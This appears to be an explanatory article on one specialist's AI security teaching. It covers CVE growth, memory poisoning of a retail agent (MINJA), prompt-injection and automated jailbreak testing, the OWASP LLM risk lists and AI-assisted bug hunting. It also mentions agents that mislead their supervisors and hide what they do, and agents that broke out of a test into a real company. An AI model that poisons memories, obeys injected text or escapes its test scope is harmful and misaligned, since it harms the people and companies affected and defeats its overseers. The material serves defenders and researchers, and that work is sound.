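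The number of flaws has become the more pressing problem, because AI tools find them faster than people can process them. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVEs by 18 September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. By 18 November the total had already passed 100,000, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). If the two counts use the same method, the daily rate roughly doubled that autumn. In September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. It included possible measures, such as how often records need correction, but set no targets or deadlines. The volume of CVEs strengthens Santos's case for machine-readable advisories, since people cannot read them all.

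### When the flaw is in a model's behaviour

Flaws in the software around a model fit this system well. For example, an agent framework might run whatever the model writes as a system command. The framework has a version number, a tester can reproduce the fault, and the maker can patch it. But the weakness may instead lie in the model itself, as it might if a researcher finds wording that makes the retailer's agent reveal other customers' addresses.

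Reproducing the flaw is harder because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) therefore recommends keeping the raw output. A good report would also give the prompt's success rate. If the prompt works with probability p on each independent try, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5%, a vendor that tries 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the flaw and wrongly closing the report. It would need 59 tries to bring that chance below 5%.

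Identifying which version has the flaw is also hard. A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, and the model's behaviour depends on the customer's instructions, tools, stored data and settings. The file hashes used in model signing identify a downloadable model exactly, but a fine-tuned copy has different hashes and may still have the flaw.

Patching fits worst, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The provider can retrain the model or filter its answers, and the retailer can restrict the agent's access to addresses. Suppose retraining cuts the attack's success rate from 5% to 0.1%. An attacker with a thousand tries still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the VEX status "fixed" would mislead customers. The status "affected", with the measured success rate and a recommended restriction, would be more accurate.

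When CSAF became an ISO standard, Santos said that it suited flaws in "cutting-edge AI solutions" as well as in older systems. CSAF does work as a file format for AI flaws, since an advisory can hold free text about rates and settings, but its fixed statuses suit models much less well. The CVE Program wrote in its 25-year report that AI flaws are "not like your standard buffer overflow" and need a new approach.

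### Responding to an attack

Some flaws are discovered only when an attacker uses them. CISA ran two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined incident, to plan how government and industry should respond to attacks on AI. Microsoft and Scale AI hosted them, and about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries took part, according to CISA. The agency published the resulting playbook in January 2025. In it, CISA asks companies to share information about AI incidents voluntarily and explains what it may do with that information. CISA quotes Santos supporting what he called the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", but does not describe any role he had in writing it or in the exercises.

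The playbook has had some influence on later policy. In *AI Incident Management*, a May presentation for NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026) adopted the playbook's definition of an AI security incident, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. They put misuse and malfunction in a separate category and planned separate guidance for each. This resembles Santos's division between securing AI and AI safety.

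CoSAI's framework gives more detail on what a company should do during an attack. Santos is not among its named leads or its ten editors, two of whom work at Cisco, but he co-chaired the board that approves CoSAI's releases.

MINJA, one attack in the framework, poisons an agent's memory. Some agents save past conversations and reuse similar ones as examples. An attacker needs only to chat with such an agent, asking questions that lead it to save false reasoning. For example, the retailer's agent might save the conclusion that a certain heater often catches fire, so any claim about it deserves a refund without a photo. When somebody later asks about that heater, the agent retrieves the record and follows it. The attacker can then claim refunds from several accounts, using messages that don't look hostile.

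The retailer's chances depend heavily on how well it has prepared. It needs logs of prompts, answers, tool use and changes to memory, along with clean backups and a named person authorized to switch the agent off. To detect the attack, it can monitor new memories for near-duplicates and odd chains of reasoning. A jump in heater refunds would be a cruder sign but probably easier to spot.

To contain the damage, the retailer should cut the agent off from the suspect memories and disable refunds. The framework recommends copying the evidence first, but the retailer would keep losing money while it did so. A sensible order would be to disable refunds at once, stop the agent from saving anything new, and then copy the memory. Investigators can use the logs to trace each bad record to the conversation that produced it.

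They then delete the bad records and reset the agent. They also have to look for memories that the agent formed by following the false ones, because these can continue the attack after the originals are deleted. A backup helps only if it predates the first poisoned conversation. Before restoring refunds, the team should repeat the attack many times, since one failed attempt proves little. The framework then calls for a review within one or two weeks and sharing the lessons with other defenders.

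The framework also includes this response as a playbook in CACAO, an OASIS format that lets software carry out security procedures. The playbook for memory attacks is not ready for automation, although CoSAI (2025) calls its playbooks "immediately usable". It uses a "decision" step and an "incident-response" type, neither of which is in the framework's own lists of what CACAO allows. It also relies on a "Memory Drift Detector" without explaining how to build one or how much drift should raise an alarm. A security team can use the playbook as a checklist, but would have to rewrite it and supply the detector before software could run it.

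## What does he teach about attacking AI systems and attacking with AI?

Santos teaches AI red teaming, in which testers attack AI systems, and AI-assisted ethical hacking, in which testers use AI to attack any kind of system, including websites with no AI in them. The two subjects share tools and vocabulary. His live course *AI Security and Red Teaming (Hacking with AI)* covers both in about three hours. Students attack language models, MCP servers and groups of agents, and use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to automate the attacks and draft the report.

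### Testing an AI system

His courses and books keep the stages of a conventional security test and add attacks that work only on AI. A retrieval-based assistant shows how the stages fit together, though the example is not his. Suppose the retailer gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from company documents. Software splits the documents into passages and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software converts the question q in the same way and compares it with each passage d, often by cosine similarity:

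sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The language model receives the closest few passages and writes an answer from them. This assistant can also read the employee's email and create calendar invitations.

In *Redefining Hacking*, Santos, Lazzara and Thurner (2025) start a red-team operation with rules of engagement and a kickoff call. The retailer's rules should say which copy of the assistant to test, which accounts the testers may use and who can stop the test. They should also cap spending, because every query costs money.

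The next step is to write a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. Santos teaches MAESTRO, a framework for examining an agent system layer by layer, alongside the OWASP lists. The retailer's testers need to know who can add documents, whose permissions the search uses and what the assistant can do unprompted. OWASP's guide to agent threats models a similar office assistant. In one scenario, a misconfiguration lets an attacker query files they shouldn't have access to. In another, instructions hidden in an email make the assistant search for private data and send it to the attacker in a calendar invitation.

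Santos teaches testing tools such as garak and PyRIT, which send large numbers of hostile prompts and score the replies. He calls this automated testing "algorithmic red teaming". One technique in *Redefining Hacking*, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, uses a second model as the attacker. The attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, a judge discards the weak ones, and the attacker builds on the rest until one works or the process reaches a set limit.

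A scanner that only sends prompts through the chat window would miss some of the retailer's worst problems, because it has no information about which documents each employee may read. So a tester should also log in as a shop assistant and ask about a file that only the personnel department can open. The tester can also add a document containing a harmless instruction, such as to include a marker word in every answer. If the word appears when a different employee asks a question, the injection worked.

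The testers should record each question, the passages the search returned, the answer, any tool the assistant used and the number of attempts. If those passages include the personnel file, the fault is in the search, even if the model did not quote it. Santos also teaches students to have agents collect evidence and draft the report, but a person still has to compare the draft with the logs.

His 2024 video course, Pearson's *Securing Generative AI*, covers defences. One lesson uses ChatML, a format that labels who supplied each part of a prompt. The labels help, but a model may still follow an instruction in a document labelled as data. Other lessons recommend safeguards that don't depend on how the model responds, such as restricting its access to other systems and securing the database of embeddings. The retailer should filter documents by the employee's permissions before the search,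 and prevent the assistant from inviting outsiders to meetings.

The testers then repeat the attack, often enough to catch one that succeeds only occasionally, and try differently worded versions of it.

### The OWASP Top 10

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). Its founder, Steve Wilson, recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that he began in spring 2023 by collecting research papers and asking ChatGPT to draft a list modelled on OWASP's older one for web applications. Nearly 500 experts then worked on it, more than 125 of them as active contributors, according to OWASP.

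The table gives the 2026 ranking, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists it, beside the closest entry from 2023.

| 2026 rank and risk | What goes wrong | 2023 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Hostile text redirects the model | 1 |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data | 6 |
| 3. Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs | 8 |
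| 4. Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or component is unsafe | 5 |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Somebody corrupts the model or the data behind it | 3 |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Heavy use overloads the system or runs up costs | 4, as model denial of service |
| 7. Misinformation | People act on false output | 9, as overreliance |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Users see instructions meant to stay hidden | None |
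| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search behind a retrieval assistant is open to attack | None |
| 10. Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 2 |

Excessive agency's rise in the ranking reflects the spread of agents. For the new edition, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' opinions with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells controls for agents, said the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency. OWASP (2023) had already described remedies, using the example of an assistant that only needs to summarise email but can also send it, so a malicious message can make it send spam. The developer can remove the sending function, give the assistant read-only access or make the user approve each message.

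Santos uses the list mainly as a syllabus. *Securing Generative AI* goes through the 2023 entries in order, and *Redefining Hacking* covers the list alongside OWASP's list for web applications. His live course adds the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published in December. The risks on that list include agents that mislead the people supervising them and "rogue agents" that conceal what they do.

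The lists help a beginner avoid missing a whole class of attack, but they rank risks across the industry, so the order may not fit a particular system. Weaknesses in embeddings rank ninth in 2026, for example, but belong near the top for the retailer's document assistant.

OWASP's records show little about what Santos contributed, so they support calling him a teacher of its material but not an author of it. OWASP's website has had an entry under his name since June 2025, but it lists no role. The 2023 edition lists contributors by first name, and he does not appear under "Omar". The acknowledgements in the guide to agent threats do not name him either, though they list Cisco as a supporter.

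### Using AI to test other systems

*Redefining Hacking* deals mostly with conventional red teaming, but its last chapter explains how AI can help with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Santos and his co-authors argue that searching for flaws by hand is too slow for modern applications and that tired people miss things, so they recommend combining manual and automated searches.

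A bounty hunter starts with reconnaissance. The bounty programme lists the domains that hunters may test, and the hunter looks for the subdomains, addresses, open ports and pages under them. Santos and colleagues suggest that AI can generate likely subdomain names from known ones and identify which services deserve attention. They gave OpenAI's o1 model a description of a database for storing this information, and it wrote the code.

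For the hunt, they used an AI feature to write a template for Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner. The template checks whether changing an account number in a web address reveals another user's profile. The example is weak because the scanner reports a flaw only if the page contains the words "Welcome, otheruser", so it would miss the flaw on most real sites. A hunter has to understand the site and correct the template before relying on a clean scan.

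AI can also rank known flaws by combining CVSS scores, which rate severity from 0 to 10, with EPSS estimates of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw and CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited. Suppose one flaw scores 9.8 for severity but has a 0.2% chance of exploitation, while another scores 7.5 and has a 40% chance. Most companies should patch the second first. This ranking helps defenders more than bounty hunters, who earn most of their money from flaws that nobody has scored yet.

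The reporting advice is more immediately useful. A model can turn rough notes into steps for reproducing the flaw, suggest a severity score and remedies, and rewrite the findings for managers. These tasks suit AI well because the hunter already knows the facts and can correct the draft.

According to the book, human hunters still have to learn what an application is supposed to do, because a flaw in business logic, such as a way around a paywall, may look like normal behaviour to a scanner. They also have to refine the exploits AI drafts and obey each programme's rules. The book warns that models may refuse legitimate requests, invent flaws, fail at attacks with several steps and struggle to find zero-days, which are flaws the product's maker doesn't yet know about.

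In a short review, Help Net Security's reviewer recommended *Redefining Hacking* to anyone who wants to understand offensive security. The reviewer praised the book's clear explanation of how red teaming, bug bounties and AI are coming together, and thought the exercises would suit newcomers. The review contains no criticism and no sign that the reviewer tried the AI techniques.

Santos's *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), which he wrote alone, gives AI a larger role than the earlier book, where it mostly helps a hunter with separate tasks. According to the contents published by Cisco Press, the new book has a chapter on building penetration-testing agents, with a section on skills for offensive security, and a case study of agent software used for cyberattacks and espionage. For defenders, it includes a chapter on building an autonomous analyst for a security operations centre and another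 on securing agents, which draws on CoSAI's Risk Map and incident framework. The publisher describes agents as working with people.

### What happened in 2026

Leading AI companies began restricting their most capable models in early 2026 because of security risks. Cisco worked with Anthropic on one of them, Mythos Preview, and gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. *AI-Powered Cyberattack Defense*, which Cisco published in June 2026, concluded that such models would sharply lower the skill needed for some kinds of attack if they became widely available. Cisco expected more flaws, more exploits and more people able to use them, with the greatest danger to owners of products that no longer receive patches.

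Mythos found thousands of zero-days, according to a Cisco Community post by Cisco's first engineer on Project Glasswing, the Anthropic initiative that used the model. *Redefining Hacking* had argued that models would struggle with zero-days because nobody can train them on unknown flaws. But most new flaws are new instances of familiar mistakes, and a model that has learned a mistake can recognise it in code it has never seen.

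The doubt about multi-step attacks also looked less justified after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test and into Hugging Face, an incident that the evaluator METR reported on in August. But the claim was only that the models of early 2025 "might not be equipped" for such attacks.

An older prediction was more accurate. *AI Security and Responsible AI Practices* (Santos and Radanliev, March 2024) included a lesson on automated vulnerability discovery and "creating exploits at scale", which is close to what Cisco now tells its customers to prepare for.

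The warning about refusals also proved correct. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) introduced a Cisco benchmark on 2 December with 1,294 challenges in attack, defence and repair. Agents work in isolated environments and must produce a result, such as a hidden string of text that proves they broke in. Ten of the 28 models have no offensive scores, eight of them because their providers refused the tasks or do not offer the models for such work.

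No model solved more than 79% of the benchmark's capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a definite answer. This should give defenders little reassurance, because the attack rankings probably leave out some of the most capable models. The ten models without offensive scores hold seven of the eight best defence scores. An attacker who can try thousands of targets also doesn't need to succeed against most of them.

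The book's warning about invented flaws is still a good reason to reproduce every finding before reporting it. Unlike Yang and Karbasi, a bounty hunter has no known answer to check a break-in against.

Deciding what an agent may attack now looks like the most important job the book leaves to people. Agents can do more of the technical work, but being able to break into a system does not give anyone permission to do so. Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. A tester who uses agents should therefore enforce the scope with network controls as well as written instructions.

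### Should hacking material be open?

Santos publishes much of his teaching material for free. His GitHub repository, h4cker, holds thousands of references, scripts and tools for ethical hacking, including material on AI security. It supplements his books and courses and serves students, defenders and people hired to attack systems legally, but anyone can download it, including criminals.

That was easier to justify when readers needed years of practice to use what they found. An agent can now read about a technique and try it on thousands of systems overnight. Defenders can use the same material, but they have to test and install a fix on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine they missed. Owners of unsupported products may have no fix to install. Offensive skills for agents add to the risk, because a person can use one without understanding it. On this view, an author who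 writes for defenders also helps attackers he would never agree to teach.

*Redefining Hacking* comes closest to a reply when it discusses limits on AI models. Santos and his co-authors call guardrails "essential for ensuring ethical AI usage" but say they can block the inputs that testers need to find a flaw. They give this as one reason why WhiteRabbitNeo, a model with fewer restrictions, is popular. The same argument applies to books and repositories, since a defender who has never seen an attack will find it hard to test for one. Hugging Face's trouble with safety filters during the July attack supports this argument.

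Santos also favours openness because it helps people learn. He compares ethical hacking to maths, because people get better at both by practising. His live course has students set up WebSploit Labs, a collection of deliberately vulnerable applications, so that they can practise without breaking into anyone else's system.

This argument works well for lessons about known kinds of flaw, which criminals can learn elsewhere and many defenders still need to learn. It is weaker for a finished tool that attacks a flaw before most users can patch it. Defenders could often test whether they are exposed without breaking in, so publishing the full attack would mostly help criminals.
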